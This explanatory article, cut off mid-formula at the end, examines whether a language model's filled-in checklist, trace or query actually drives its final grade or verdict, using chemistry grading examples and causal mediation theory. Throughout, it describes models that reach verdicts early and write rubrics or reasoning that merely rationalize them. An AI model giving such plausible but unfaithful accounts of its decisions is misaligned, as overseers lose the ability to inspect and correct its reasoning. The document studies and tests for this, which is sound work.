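# Testing whether a language model's rubric or checklist determines its decision

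## Why is agreement between a rubric and a decision not enough?

A rubric is an explicit list of criteria for judging a piece of work. Rubrics come from educational measurement and are now also used with large language models, which are programs that generate text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys how rubrics are used in evaluating and training these models and in safety work. In the finest-grained rubrics in its classification, each criterion is a statement about the work that the evaluator marks true or false.

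The evaluator is often a language model. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), a judge model reads a source, an output and a rubric, answers each check Yes or No, and passes the output only if every answer is Yes. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark for language models, uses five judge models, which must each return their judgments in a fixed format that software can read.

In what practitioners call *schema-guided reasoning*, a model must fill in a schema, a template with set fields in a set order, before it gives its final verdict. Some systems enforce the schema during generation by ruling out every token that would break it. The schema can be a rubric, a list of sub-questions about a claim, a query over a table or a step-by-step trace of a program. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) explain in *Breaking the Chain* that people want this because a person can inspect the intermediate steps, find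 the faulty one and intervene, which matters in fields such as medicine and law. For example, a teacher who disagrees with one line of a filled-in rubric expects to correct that line and see the grade change.

The usual evidence that a verdict came from the structure above it, such as a rubric or checklist, is that the two agree. Somov and colleagues found that when the structure is edited, the verdict often no longer agrees with it.

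### A chemistry answer and its checklist

*Breaking the Chain* has two versions, which report different numbers. The later one includes an example from RiceChem, a collection of college chemistry answers with grading checklists. Students are given the energies needed to remove the third, fourth and fifth electrons from a silicon atom (3231, 4356 and 16091 kJ/mol) and must explain why they rise and why the last is so much larger. The checklist has eight items, including whether the student correctly cites the reduced repulsion between electrons and whether the student sees that the fifth electron comes from an inner shell with a smaller radius. Qwen-3 8B, a small open model, marked seven items True and one False, then gave a final grade of 7.

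Four terms describe this case and every other one:

- The *input*, X, is what the model has to judge: here the question and the student's answer.
- The *mediator*, M, is the structure that the model writes between input and decision: here the filled-in checklist.
- The *decision*, Y, is the final output: here the grade of 7.
- The *decision rule*, C, is a fixed function that computes the decision a mediator implies. Here it counts the items marked True, so C(M) = 7.

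The rule exists outside the model, and anyone can apply it by hand. But the model produces the digit 7 by the same process that produces all its other text, and that process need not involve counting.

Comparing Y with C(M) does catch some failures. The same version includes a second trace, in which the same model graded a weaker answer to the same question. That checklist has four items marked True, which implies a grade of 4 under the stated counting rule, but the model gave a 6. The paper describes the checklist as supporting the 6. A reader can see the mismatch without running an experiment. Either the model miscounted or the grade came from somewhere other than the checklist.

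*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) uses an audit of this kind. An auditor model reads a judge's explanation and its verdict on a rubric item, then decides whether the explanation logically supports the verdict. It marks the pair inconsistent if the explanation contradicts the verdict, fails to justify it or is too vague. The audit can catch unsupported verdicts, but when a pair is consistent, like the seven True items and the grade of 7, it doesn't show how the judge reached the verdict.

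### Why writing the checklist first settles little

The model produces its answer in two stages. It writes the checklist from the student's answer, and then it writes the grade with both the answer and the checklist in view. In symbols:

p(M, Y | X) = p(M | X) · p(Y | X, M)

The left side is the probability of a particular checklist and grade together, given the student's answer. *Unveiling and Causalizing CoT* (2025) has the same decomposition for a chain of thought, the free-form reasoning a model writes before an answer. The decomposition follows from the definition of conditional probability and holds for any two quantities, so it gives no information about what drives the grade.

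That information is in the second factor, p(Y | X, M). At one extreme, this factor equals p(Y | M), and the student's answer affects the grade only through the checklist. At the other extreme, it equals p(Y | X), and the checklist has no effect on the grade. Most real cases could lie anywhere in between. Writing the checklist first lets the grade depend on it, but the student's answer is still in the context when the model reaches the grade. The model can go back to that answer, or draw on what it learned in training about how such answers usually score.

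### Three arrangements behind the same page

Suppose the model grades the way the teacher is counting on. The student's answer determines which items the model marks True, and those marks alone determine the grade of 7. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call this a causal chain in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*

A checklist and a grade can agree even when there is no causal link between them. A good answer may lead the model to mark many items True and, separately, to give a high grade. Bao and colleagues call this a common cause, and they describe the model's written reasoning in such a case as "explaining", reserving "reasoning" for a causal chain. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) adopts the same classification and likewise treats the reasoning in this case as closer to an explanation of the model's hidden belief.

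The model may also have decided on a 7 before it writes the first True, and then fill in the checklist to fit. The written grade can't affect text that comes before it, so the checklist must be shaped by an internal state, computed from the student's answer, that already amounts to a verdict. This is a special kind of common cause. It needs separate treatment because the checklist now reflects the verdict, and the model may or may not use the checklist when it writes the grade.

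The input and the written reasoning can also both influence the answer. Bao and colleagues call this "full connection", and it was the most common pattern in their experiments, occurring in 10 of 24 model-task pairs. They tested models from the GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 generation, which are now old.

All of these arrangements can produce seven True items followed by a 7. Collecting pages from a thousand students would not distinguish them, because good answers would get many True marks and high grades under every arrangement. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) includes a statistical measure of agreement called schematic adherence. It is the share of variance (R²) in a judge's overall verdict that a regression on its scores for the separate criteria explains. The paper cites values from 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1-32B to 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini. A value of 0.10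 is a warning, since the fitted combinations of the criteria explain so little of the verdict. A high value would be welcome, but the grade might still not depend on the checklist, because two results of a common cause can correlate as strongly as they would if one determined the other.

Agreement is not enough because unedited runs pair each student's answer only with the checklist the model wrote for it, although the model could in principle grade that answer with any checklist. Somov and colleagues turn off random sampling, so the same input always produces the same checklist. The checklist (the mediator, M) therefore never varies when the student's answer (the input, X) is held fixed, and nobody can observe what grade the model would have given with a different checklist.

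### Setting the checklist by hand

An experimenter can create the missing combination by leaving the student's answer unchanged, switching one checklist item from True to False so that six remain True, and asking the model for the grade again. If the grade depends only on the checklist, it should now be 6. If the model derives the checklist and the grade separately from the student's answer, the grade should stay at 7. In the printed RiceChem case, the model wrote 6.

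Causal theory has a notation for this, due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The expression do(M = m*) means that someone has set the mediator to the value m* from outside, cutting whatever would normally have produced it. The quantity of interest is

p(Y | X = x, do(M = m*))

the probability of each grade for this particular student's answer once the checklist has been set to m*. This differs from p(Y | M = m*), which describes the grades on pages where the model itself wrote that checklist. Those pages mostly belong to other students with somewhat weaker answers. A grade of 6 on them may reflect the six True items or the weaker answers, and the two explanations come bundled together. Under do(M = m*) the answer stays the same and only the checklist moves.

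Bao and colleagues replaced numbers in GPT-3.5-Turbo's written reasoning with random digits and checked whether the model still reached the right answer. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, accuracy fell from 0.742 to 0.018, so the answers depended heavily on the reasoning. On the addition of long numbers, accuracy went from 0.782 to 0.764, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model wrote out its working in both tasks, but apparently didn't need it for the addition. Bao and colleagues observe that this kind of disconnection is hard to detect from the response alone until the reasoning and answer openly contradict each other.

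*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) makes a similar intervention on the input to a rubric judge. It first reports an association between the wording of rubric items and the verdicts on them, which could arise because some items are harder to satisfy. It therefore holds the conversation and rubric fixed and swaps a response written to satisfy the rubric for one written to violate it. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reversed its verdict as expected in only 37.7% of pairs, though the paper acknowledges that some of the constructed responses may have been faulty. This experiment changes the input, X, and keeps the criteria fixed, whereas the test discussed here changes M and keeps X fixed, but both intervene because an association alone can have another explanation.

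Editing a model's written reasoning does not cleanly distinguish a verdict the model settled on early from one the reasoning caused. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) studied five small models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict the final answer at the last token before the reasoning began. On questions about whether a historical statement contains an anachronism, the probe was nearly perfect for every model. Replacing the written reasoning with an ellipsis seldom changed the answer. In 18 of the 20 pairings of model and task, at most 20% of answers flipped. But when the researchers substituted reasoning with a mistake that implied the opposite answer, more than half of the anachronism answers flipped in every model. The models often followed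 the altered reasoning even though they could usually reach their original answer without any.

A model could settle on a grade of 7 before writing the checklist and still write 6 if the checklist is then edited to have six True items. A grade that follows the edit therefore shows that the checklist has some influence, but not that the original 7 came from the original checklist.

The evidence that models reach a verdict early comes mostly from free-form reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could predict from activations whether a model would call an external tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. When they changed the decision by altering the activations, the reasoning often rationalized the new decision. For rubrics, the nearest sign is the halo effect, known from human raters, in which an overall impression influences the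 scores on separate criteria. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found a mean residual correlation of 0.26 between trait scores in essay grading, with individual judge models between 0.15 and 0.49, and warns that such values depend strongly on how the analyst calibrates the scale. Scores would be expected to correlate if the verdict came first, but they can also correlate for other reasons. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gave the judge one criterion at a time in its main runs to guard against this effect.

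### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes *plausible* explanations, which convince people, from *faithful* ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its prediction. Its example is a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

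The silicon checklist is highly plausible, and all eight of its marks match the reference marking that comes with the dataset. These matches show that the checklist assesses the student's answer correctly, but it is faithful only if the model's grade depends on it. A teacher who checks every line against the exam paper and finds no error still can't tell whether it does.

Jacovi and Goldberg advise against asking people to rate faithfulness, because human ratings measure plausibility. They also warn against trusting a method just because it looks interpretable by design. This warning fits schema-guided reasoning well, since a form with labelled fields looks more like a working mechanism than a paragraph of prose does. Editing the checklist avoids the first problem because, after an item is flipped, the test compares the new grade with C(m*), the grade that the edited checklist implies. Here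 C(m*) is 6, although the student still deserves a 7. A model that still gives a 7 is right about the chemistry but has not followed its checklist.

Jacovi and Goldberg also expected that no explanation method would be faithful on every input, and that a single counterexample would therefore not be very informative. They called for measuring the degree of faithfulness for a given model, task or region of inputs.

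## How is the test run, step by step?

Somov and colleagues run the test with a short procedure that they print as Algorithm 1. The model answers twice about each case. The first time, it writes both the mediator and the decision. The second time, it starts from an edited mediator and writes only the decision. The steps for one case are:

1. The experimenter prompts the model with the input, and the model replies with a mediator, m̂, and a decision, ŷ.
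2. A program parses the reply: it separates m̂ from ŷ and turns both into values it can compare.
3. The program compares m̂ with the reference mediator that comes with the dataset.
4. The program edits the mediator. If m̂ was wrong, the program replaces it with the reference. If m̂ was right, the program changes it so that it implies a different decision. The result in both cases is m*.
5. The program applies the decision rule to the edited mediator and stores the result, C(m*).
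6. The model receives the same input together with m* and gives a new decision, ŷ*.
7. The program compares ŷ* with C(m*), and also compares the original ŷ with C(m̂).

The test's scores are the rates at which these comparisons match across a dataset. No human grader or second model has to judge the new decision, because step 5 has already fixed what it should be. But the procedure needs a dataset with a reference mediator for every case and a task with a fixed decision rule. Somov and colleagues list the need for reference mediators as a limitation, since many real-world datasets have none.

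### The first reply

The prompt contains the task instructions, a few finished examples in the required format and then the case itself. In RiceChem, the case is an exam question, a student's answer and a blank checklist in which every line ends with a slot for True or False. The instructions require the model to keep the wording and order of the items and fill in only the slots, so that the program can compare the reply with the reference line by line.

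Somov and colleagues run every model at temperature 0, so it always picks the most probable next token. Random sampling therefore can't explain a grade that changes between the first query and the second.

The Qwen 3 models also run with their reasoning mode switched off. In that mode, a model writes free-form reasoning before its reply. It could work out a grade there, and that grade would remain in the context after the checklist was edited.

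### Which edit a case receives

A mediator counts as correct only if it matches the reference exactly, which is harder when the checklist is long. Sonkar, Ni and colleagues (2024) introduced the chemistry data in *Automated Long Answer Grading with RiceChem Dataset* and trained classifiers to mark single checklist items. Their best classifier marked 86.8% of items correctly. If its errors were independent, it would mark all eight items of the silicon question correctly only about 32% of the time.

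When the model's rubric or checklist is wrong, the program corrects it. The test then measures whether the model's decision improves too.

If the mediator is correct, there is nothing to repair, so the program makes a counterfactual edit, which Somov and colleagues call a Local Edit. In a checklist, it flips one item, which makes that item false for the student's answer. The test is whether the model then gives the grade that the edited checklist implies, even though the student doesn't deserve it.

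After a correction, the student's answer and the checklist support the same grade, but after a counterfactual edit they support different grades. The model's grade might therefore follow the edited checklist more often after one kind of edit than the other, so the results for each are worth reporting separately.

Each case receives only one edit, chosen according to the model's first reply, so two models can receive different edits for the same student. A model that fills in checklists well will receive mostly counterfactual edits, and a weaker one mostly corrections.

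### How the model receives the edited mediator

A chat model works on one text divided into turns. The user's turn holds the prompt, and the model normally writes the whole next turn. In the second query, the experimenter writes the beginning of the model's turn. This prefix contains the full checklist with the edited values and ends with the label for the decision, which is "Final grade (0-8):" in the printed RiceChem examples and "Final Verdict:" in the fact-checking task. The model continues from the colon, so it only has to write the grade or verdict.

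Delivering the edit this way keeps the checklist where it was in the first reply, after the student's answer and directly before the grade. The model processes the experimenter's tokens the same way it processes its own, and nothing in the text marks them as someone else's. The standard prompt also doesn't mention that an edit is possible. Somov and colleagues tried stronger prompts that do, and a version in which an external tool applies the decision rule.

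The method requires control over the model's side of the conversation. If a service accepts only user messages, the experimenter would have to put the edited checklist in one of them, making it a claim by the user. The model could dispute it, or fill in a new checklist and grade from that. The experiment would then measure how far the model defers to a user rather than whether it relies on its own checklist.

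Somov and colleagues therefore use models with public weights, which they can run themselves. They note that most closed models don't allow this kind of control. The twelve models in the later version of their paper range from 1.7 billion parameters (Qwen-3 1.7B) to 235 billion (Qwen3-235B-A22B).

Besides the edit, the second query has a slightly different grade label. The model writes "Final grade:" in its first reply, while the printed prefix has "Final grade (0-8):". Algorithm 1 has no step that sends the model's own unedited checklist back as a prefix, but anyone repeating the test could easily add one. If the grade changed even with the unedited checklist, the cause would be the way the checklist was sent back, not the edit.

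### The four datasets

The first version of *Breaking the Chain* uses RiceChem, AVeriTeC and TabFact, and the later version adds CRUXEval. The case counts below come from the later version.

| Dataset | Input (X) | Mediator (M) | Decision rule (C) | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | Exam question and student's answer | Checklist of rubric items | Count the items marked True | 1,233 |
| AVeriTeC | Claim, with questions and explanations | Yes-or-no answer to each question | Turn the answers into Supported or Refuted | 178 |
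| TabFact | Table and a claim about it | Query in a small formal language | Run the query on the table | 1,252 |
| CRUXEval | Short Python function and its arguments | Trace of the variables, line by line | Finish the computation from the traced values | 788 |

RiceChem comes from a college chemistry course. Sonkar and colleagues report that teaching assistants marked 1,264 answers to four exam questions, using 27 rubric items. According to *Autorubric* (2026), which presents a framework for grading with rubrics, the four questions have 8, 6, 7 and 6 items. *Autorubric* drops the columns in the raw files that flag wrong or blank answers. If the grade is a count, it must exclude these columns, because a True in a column headed "incorrect" would otherwise earn the student a point. The silicon checklist that Somov and colleagues print contains only the eight items that give credit.

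The course's original marking scheme gives each item its own point value and adds up the values earned. Somov and colleagues simplify this by giving every item one point, so a grade of 7 in their test means that seven items were marked True, and it may differ from the score the student received.

*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) contains 4,568 real claims that fact-checking organisations had investigated. Annotators broke the evidence for each claim into questions and answers, averaging about 2.6 questions per claim. The test uses only 178 of these claims, about 4%. A small share is unsurprising, because the test needs True or False answers and only 17% of the answers in the full dataset are yes-or-no. The test also allows only two verdicts, Supported and Refuted, while the original dataset has two more, for claims with too little evidence and for claims with conflicting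 or selectively chosen evidence.

In TabFact, the model translates a claim about a table into a query and then states what the query returns. Suppose the claim is that a team won more than five matches. A query in the required language could be

greater{count{filter_eq{all_rows; result; won}}; 5}=True

The query selects the rows where the result is "won", counts them and checks whether the count exceeds 5. If the table shows seven wins, the query returns True. A counterfactual edit has to make it return False, for example by replacing "greater" with "less".

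In CRUXEval, the model predicts what short Python functions return. It first writes a trace, which lists the value of every variable after each line runs, and then gives the return value. An edit changes the value of a variable in the trace.

### Two chemistry answers, worked through

The paper's two RiceChem examples are the Qwen-3 8B traces on the silicon question described earlier. Example A shows a counterfactual edit, and Example B shows a correction. The table lists every checklist item, slightly shortened.

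| Checklist item | A: model's own | A: edited | B: model's own | B: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cites reduced repulsion between electrons | True | True | True | True |
| 2. Relates this to reduced potential energy | True | True | False | False |
| 3. Third and fourth electrons feel the same core charge | True | True | False | False |
| 4. Third and fourth electrons leave the n=3 shell, same radius | True | True | False | False |
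| 5. Fifth electron leaves the n=2 shell, higher core charge | True | True | True | False |
| 6. Fifth electron leaves the n=2 shell, smaller radius | True | True | True | True |
| 7. Correctly explains how potential energy relates to ionization energy | True | False | True | False |
| 8. Partially explains this relationship | False | False | False | False |
| **Grade implied by the count** | **7** | **6** | **4** | **2** |
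| **Grade given by the model** | **7** | **6** | **6** | **2** |

The student in Example A writes that each removal leaves less repulsion between the remaining electrons. The third and fourth electrons come from the n=3 shell and are attracted by a core charge of +4, while the fifth comes from the n=2 shell and is attracted by a core charge of +12. The student also uses Coulomb's law to connect potential energy with ionization energy. The model's checklist matches the reference on all eight lines, so the next step is a counterfactual edit.

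The program changes item 7 from True to False, but the student's answer still contains the passage on Coulomb's law that earned the mark. The model then outputs 6.0, so the case is consistent before and after the edit.

The student in Example B mentions reduced repulsion and places the fifth electron in an inner orbital, but never mentions potential energy and claims that the same positive charge acts on all the electrons. Only items 1 and 6 are therefore True in the reference checklist. The model also marked items 5 and 7 True, so the program replaces its checklist with the reference and asks for the grade again. The model writes 2.0, the grade that the corrected checklist implies.

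Somov and colleagues present Example B as a grade that moves from 6 to 2 after the correction. But the model had marked four items True, which implies a grade of 4, so its grade was already two points too high before the correction.

The correction removed two True marks, which under the counting rule should lower the grade by two points, from 4 to 2. The grade fell by four points, from 6 to 2, because the model broke the rule in its first reply and followed it in its second. Example B is still a successful correction, since the final grade matches the corrected checklist. But it doesn't show consistency both before and after the edit, because the original checklist implies a grade of 4, not 6.

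The printed example may also contain a mistake. If the model marked six items True and the paper reproduces the checklist incorrectly, the case would be consistent throughout. The printed grade and checklist aren't enough to tell whether this happened.

### A program trace

CRUXEval requires the model to do more than count. In the paper's small example, the model writes a correct trace in which the variable y is 4. The program changes the 4 to a 7, and the function should then return 14.

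The edited trace contains y = 7 but not 14. To get 14 from 7, the model has to use the code, which specifies what the function does with y before returning a value. A function that returned y + 1 would give 8 from the same trace. The decision rule therefore needs both the trace and the code, which is part of the input, X.

A second example, a correction, has the same feature. The model first gives the wrong return value 'hi!'. The corrected trace shows the variable `out` with the value 'HI', and the expected answer is 'HI!'. The exclamation mark isn't in the trace, so the model has to get it from the function.

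TabFact works the same way, since nobody can run a query without the table. For these two datasets the rule is C(M, X), a function of both the mediator and the input, so a model that solves the CRUXEval case correctly must go back to the input after reading the mediator. In RiceChem, the rule computes the grade from the checklist alone, without using the student's answer.

With the counterfactual trace, a model can also fail the test even though it is right about what the program does. Running the code from the beginning gives y = 4, whatever the trace contains. To reach 14, the model has to accept the trace's value for y and still use the code to compute the return value. If it recomputes everything from the code, it will give the original output and fail.

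### What a valid edit requires

Comparing the new decision with the edited mediator is informative only if the edit changes the decision that the mediator implies. Counterfactual edits to a RiceChem checklist do this because flipping one item always changes the count by one. A correction may leave the count unchanged. For example, if the model wrongly marks item 4 True and item 5 False, correcting both cancels out, and a model that ignored the checklist and repeated its first grade could pass.

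Some edits in the other datasets also leave the result unchanged. In the example of the team with seven wins, changing the threshold from 5 to 6 alters the query, but it still returns True. In a trace, changing the value of a variable that the rest of the function never uses has no effect on the output. Two queries can also differ in form and mean the same thing, as greater{A; B} and less{B; A} do. If the program compared queries by their exact text, it would treat one as an error and "correct" it to the other, with no change in the result. Computing C before and after each edit identifies these cases, which can then be set aside.

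Even when the implied decision changes, the model's original decision may already equal the new target. For example, a model could fill in a checklist with four True items, ignore it, and give the student the 2 that the answer deserves. If the corrected checklist then implies a 2, the model can match it by repeating its original score. Checking whether C(m*) differs from the original decision ŷ, as well as from C(m̂), would catch this.

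The edited mediator must also remain valid. Items 7 and 8 of the silicon checklist exclude each other, because a student explains the relationship either correctly or partially, and the instructions forbid marking both True. In Example A, flipping item 8 to True would give eight True items and an implied grade of 8, but the checklist would break this rule. A valid checklist can imply a grade of at most 7, although the label in the prefix gives the range as 0 to 8. If the model did not write 8 after this edit, the invalid checklist might be the reason.

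Keeping the checklist valid can conflict with changing the decision. The most natural way to downgrade the student on this point is to mark item 7 False and item 8 True, which turns a correct explanation into a partial one. That checklist is valid but still has seven True items. Example A avoids this by marking both items False, so the student gets no credit for the explanation.

Edited traces and queries must also be valid. If an edit changes a variable on one line of a trace, later lines that depend on that variable must change as well, or the trace contradicts itself and has no single implied output. An edited query must still run as a program and keep the =True or =False ending that the task requires.

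Finally, the model has to know the decision rule, because otherwise it can't work out which decision the mediator implies. RiceChem's instructions state that the grade equals the number of items marked True. But an earlier sentence of the prompt says the checklist has "weights", although the printed checklist shows none, and a model that acted on that word might not simply count the items. TabFact's instructions define each operation in the query language, and for CRUXEval the rule is the behaviour of Python, which the models know from training.

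AVeriTeC is the weak case because its instructions contain no rule for getting from the checklist answers to the verdict. They define True as yes and False as no, and require the verdict to be based on the filled-in checklist. If two of three answers are True, a rule that requires every answer to be True gives Refuted, while a majority rule gives Supported. The finished examples in the prompt may suggest a pattern, but a few examples will often fit more than one rule.

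The original annotators had no such rule either. Schlichtkrull and colleagues gave the questions and answers to a new annotator, who reached a verdict and wrote a justification that could draw on common sense as well as the evidence. In one of their examples, the claim is that half of a group had been vaccinated by 1 February, and the evidence shows 33% on 31 January. The annotator may reason that a jump to 50% in one day is unlikely and reject the claim. That conclusion depends on what the answers mean, so it can't be derived from a pattern of yes and no.

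The rule in the test appears to use only the pattern of True and False answers. In the version with a tool, the tool receives a list of these values without the text of the questions and returns a verdict. But the wording of a question can reverse what an answer implies. A yes to "Did the ministry publish this figure?" would support a claim about the figure, while a yes to "Has the ministry withdrawn this figure?" would count against it. A model that reads the questions and weighs the answers sensibly could therefore reach a different verdict from the rule's. When a model's verdict on an edited AVeriTeC checklist doesn't match the one the rule implies, the model may have bypassed the checklist or applied a different rule to it.

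## What causal effect does the edit measure?

When the experimenter marks item 7 of the silicon checklist False and the grade falls from 7 to 6, the lost point is an effect of the checklist on the grade for one student's answer. Statisticians distinguish this from the effect of the answer on the grade, and from the part of the answer's effect that passes through the checklist. A model can show a large effect of one kind and none of another.

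### Two grades for one student

The notation of *potential outcomes* keeps these effects apart. Y(x, m) is the decision the model would give if the input were x and the mediator were m, whether or not anyone runs that combination. M(x) is the mediator the model writes by itself when it receives x. An ordinary run therefore produces Y(x, M(x)), and the effect of an edit is

Y(x, m*) − Y(x, m), where m = M(x)

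In Example A, the effect is 6 − 7 = −1. Verdicts such as Supported and Refuted can't be subtracted, so the experimenter checks whether the two verdicts differ.

Researchers in a medical trial can't observe the same patient treated and untreated at the same time. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, describe this as the fundamental problem of causal inference, and researchers work around it by comparing averages over groups. A language model, however, can grade the same student's answer both with and without the edit. The second query uses the same weights and carries nothing over from the first, so the experimenter sees both grades.

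A causal effect is *identified* if the available data determine its value. The experimenter can identify the effect of an edit because they set M. Keeping x the same in both runs removes the student's answer as a common cause of the checklist and the grade.

We must also assume what Imai and colleagues call *consistency*, which means that a given value of the mediator leads to the same outcome whether the subject arrived at it or the experimenter assigned it. In experiments on people, this often requires keeping the subjects unaware of the manipulation. With a language model, consistency in this narrow sense holds almost by construction, since nothing in the prefix marks who wrote it. This doesn't settle whether the model treats a checklist it would never have written the same way as its own.

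### Swapping answers and checklists

*Mediation analysis* studies how an effect passes through an intermediate variable, and it starts from a change in the input. Let x be a strong answer and x′ a weak answer to the same exam question. The *total effect* of moving from x to x′ is the difference between two ordinary runs:

TE = Y(x′, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x))

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, defines the part that passes through the mediator as the *natural indirect effect*:

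NIE = Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x))

To measure it, the experimenter keeps the strong student's answer and gives the model the checklist it wrote for the weak student. The *natural direct effect* comes from the opposite swap, in which the model keeps the strong student's checklist and receives the weak student's answer:

NDE = Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x))

The experimenter can also choose any checklist m and attach it to both answers. The difference in grades is then the *controlled direct effect*:

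CDE(m) = Y(x′, m) − Y(x, m)

Pearl explains that holding the mediator constant blocks the indirect route and leaves the direct one, but that no variable can be held constant to block the direct route. There is therefore no controlled indirect effect, and the indirect effect has to be defined using M(x′), the value the mediator would have taken under the other input.

Suppose the model writes seven True marks for the strong answer and four for the weak one. The table shows five imaginary models. Some of them grade the student's answer twice, once by reading it and once by counting the True marks, and then combine the two grades.

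| How the model grades | Strong answer, its own checklist | Strong answer, weak student's checklist | Weak answer, strong student's checklist | Weak answer, its own checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts the True marks | 7 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Reads the answer and ignores the checklist | 7 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Gives the answer twice the weight of the checklist | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Takes the lower of the two grades | 7 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
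| Takes the higher of the two grades | 7 | 7 | 7 | 4 |

The columns for ordinary runs are the same in every row, so unedited grades can't distinguish these models. The total effect is −3 for every model. It is entirely indirect for the model that counts and entirely direct for the model that ignores the checklist. The model that weighs the two has an indirect effect of −1 and a direct effect of −2.

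The last two rows behave less tidily. When the model takes the lower grade, each swap alone costs three points, so the direct and indirect effects add up to −6, twice the total. When it takes the higher grade, neither swap alone changes anything, and the effects add up to 0. Pearl proves that the sum equals the total only in special cases, such as linear models. The relation that always holds uses the direct effect of the reverse change, from x′ back to x:

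TE(x → x′) = NIE(x → x′) − NDE(x′ → x)

For the model that takes the higher grade, the indirect effect is 0. The reverse direct effect compares the strong and weak answers under the weak student's checklist, which gives 7 − 4 = 3. Subtracting this from the indirect effect gives the correct total effect, 0 − 3 = −3.

### What the protocol leaves unmeasured

Somov and colleagues never change x within a case, so their protocol doesn't measure the direct effect. It doesn't measure the indirect effect either, because the edited checklist is a reference or perturbed checklist that the model might not have written for any other student.

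A model can therefore pass even if the checklist doesn't fully determine its grade. Suppose the experimenter flips one of the strong student's seven True marks to False. The model that counts and the model that takes the lower grade both now give a 6, so both pass, although the second is still grading the answer directly. Giving both models the weak answer with the strong student's checklist would distinguish them, because the model that counts would give a 7 and the other a 4.

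Raising the count also distinguishes them. If the weak student's checklist gains a fifth True mark, the model that takes the lower grade stays at 4 and fails. Edits that raise the implied grade and edits that lower it therefore test different things, and pooling their results can hide the fact that a model responds in only one direction.

The size of an indirect effect also depends on how much the checklists vary between students. If a model's grades followed every edit but the model wrote the same checklist for everyone, the indirect effect would be zero, because M(x′) = M(x). Any differences between the students' grades would then have to come directly from their answers. The edit therefore measures how strongly the grade responds to the checklist, but not how much the difference between two students' answers affects their grades through the checklist, which is the indirect effect.

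Imai and colleagues warn that when effects differ between cases, showing separately that better answers produce more True marks and that more True marks produce higher grades may not establish that better answers earn higher grades through the checklist. As an artificial example, suppose that on one exam question a better answer adds two True marks, but each mark lowers the grade by one point. On another question, a better answer removes one True mark, and each mark raises the grade by two points. On average, a better answer adds half a mark and each mark adds half a point, yet on both questions the better answer loses two points through the checklist. Running the swap for each pair of students avoids this problem because it measures the indirect effect itself.

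### Why swaps are easier with a model than with patients

Researchers in medicine have long argued about whether anyone can measure natural effects. In *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (1992), Robins and Greenland showed that an experiment that randomizes only the exposure can't separate direct and indirect effects without special assumptions, even if each patient goes through both conditions. They called these effects "pure". *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (2015) recounts that Pearl renamed them "natural", and adds that the assumptions behind them may be too restrictive for many health applications.

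The difficulty is a quantity like Y(x, M(x′)), the outcome under one condition with the mediator at the value it would have under another. Naimi et al. (2014) call this a cross-world counterfactual. An example is a patient's outcome without treatment but with as much aspirin as that patient would have taken under treatment. Learning that amount requires treating the patient, so the same patient can't also be observed untreated at that time.

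Imai and colleagues propose a *crossover design* to get around this. The experimenter gives each subject one treatment and records the mediator, then gives the same subject the other treatment while holding the mediator at the recorded value. The design works if consistency holds and the first period doesn't affect the second. The second condition may fail for people because they can remember the first period, but a model queried afresh has no record of it.

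The experimenter can therefore run the model on x′, save the checklist, and place it after x as a prefix. Rocchetti and Ferrara's *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Large Language Models* describes the same kind of swap inside a network. The experimenter runs the model on two sentences, such as "The accountant said that" and "The man said that", and copies the output of one internal component, rather than readable text, from one run into the other.

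Swaps also need no reference mediator, since the model supplies both checklists. Because the model wrote both, a swap doesn't create a combination of answers that the model would never produce, such as True on both item 7 and item 8 in a model that follows the instructions. But the two inputs must have the same checklist items. RiceChem suits swaps well because many students answered each question. In AVeriTeC, each claim has its own questions, so one claim's checklist usually makes no sense for another.

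The direct swap resembles a well-known experiment on discrimination, which Imai and colleagues discuss. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés with either white-sounding or African American-sounding names, aiming to vary the applicant's perceived race while keeping perceived qualifications constant. Résumés with white-sounding names received more callbacks. Similarly, if two students' answers have the same checklist but receive different grades, something in the answers affects the grade other than through the checklist.

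The result of this swap can depend on the checklist chosen. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the treatment works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero because the patient takes no aspirin when untreated, but the controlled direct effect at a higher aspirin level is not zero. A grading model might reread the student's answer only when the checklist has six or more True marks. Swapping answers under a checklist with four would then show no effect. One remedy is to average the effect over a stated distribution of checklists, such as all those the model wrote for one exam question. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) calls such an average a *standardized direct effect*.

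### The appeal to the front-door criterion

Somov and colleagues present their protocol as an application of Pearl's *front-door criterion*. In the first version of *Breaking the Chain*, they write that producing a mediator and then a decision corresponds to a front-door structure, in which M fully mediates the path from X to Y.

The criterion addresses a problem in observational data. Suppose researchers want to know whether smoking causes lung cancer, but an unobserved gene may cause both the cancer and the craving for nicotine. If smoking affects cancer only through tar in the lungs, they can estimate its effect from records of smoking, tar and cancer without observing the gene. The criterion has these conditions:

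- M lies on every causal path from X to Y.
- X and M have no unblocked common cause.
- Conditioning on X blocks every non-causal path between M and Y.

If they hold, the effect of X on Y is

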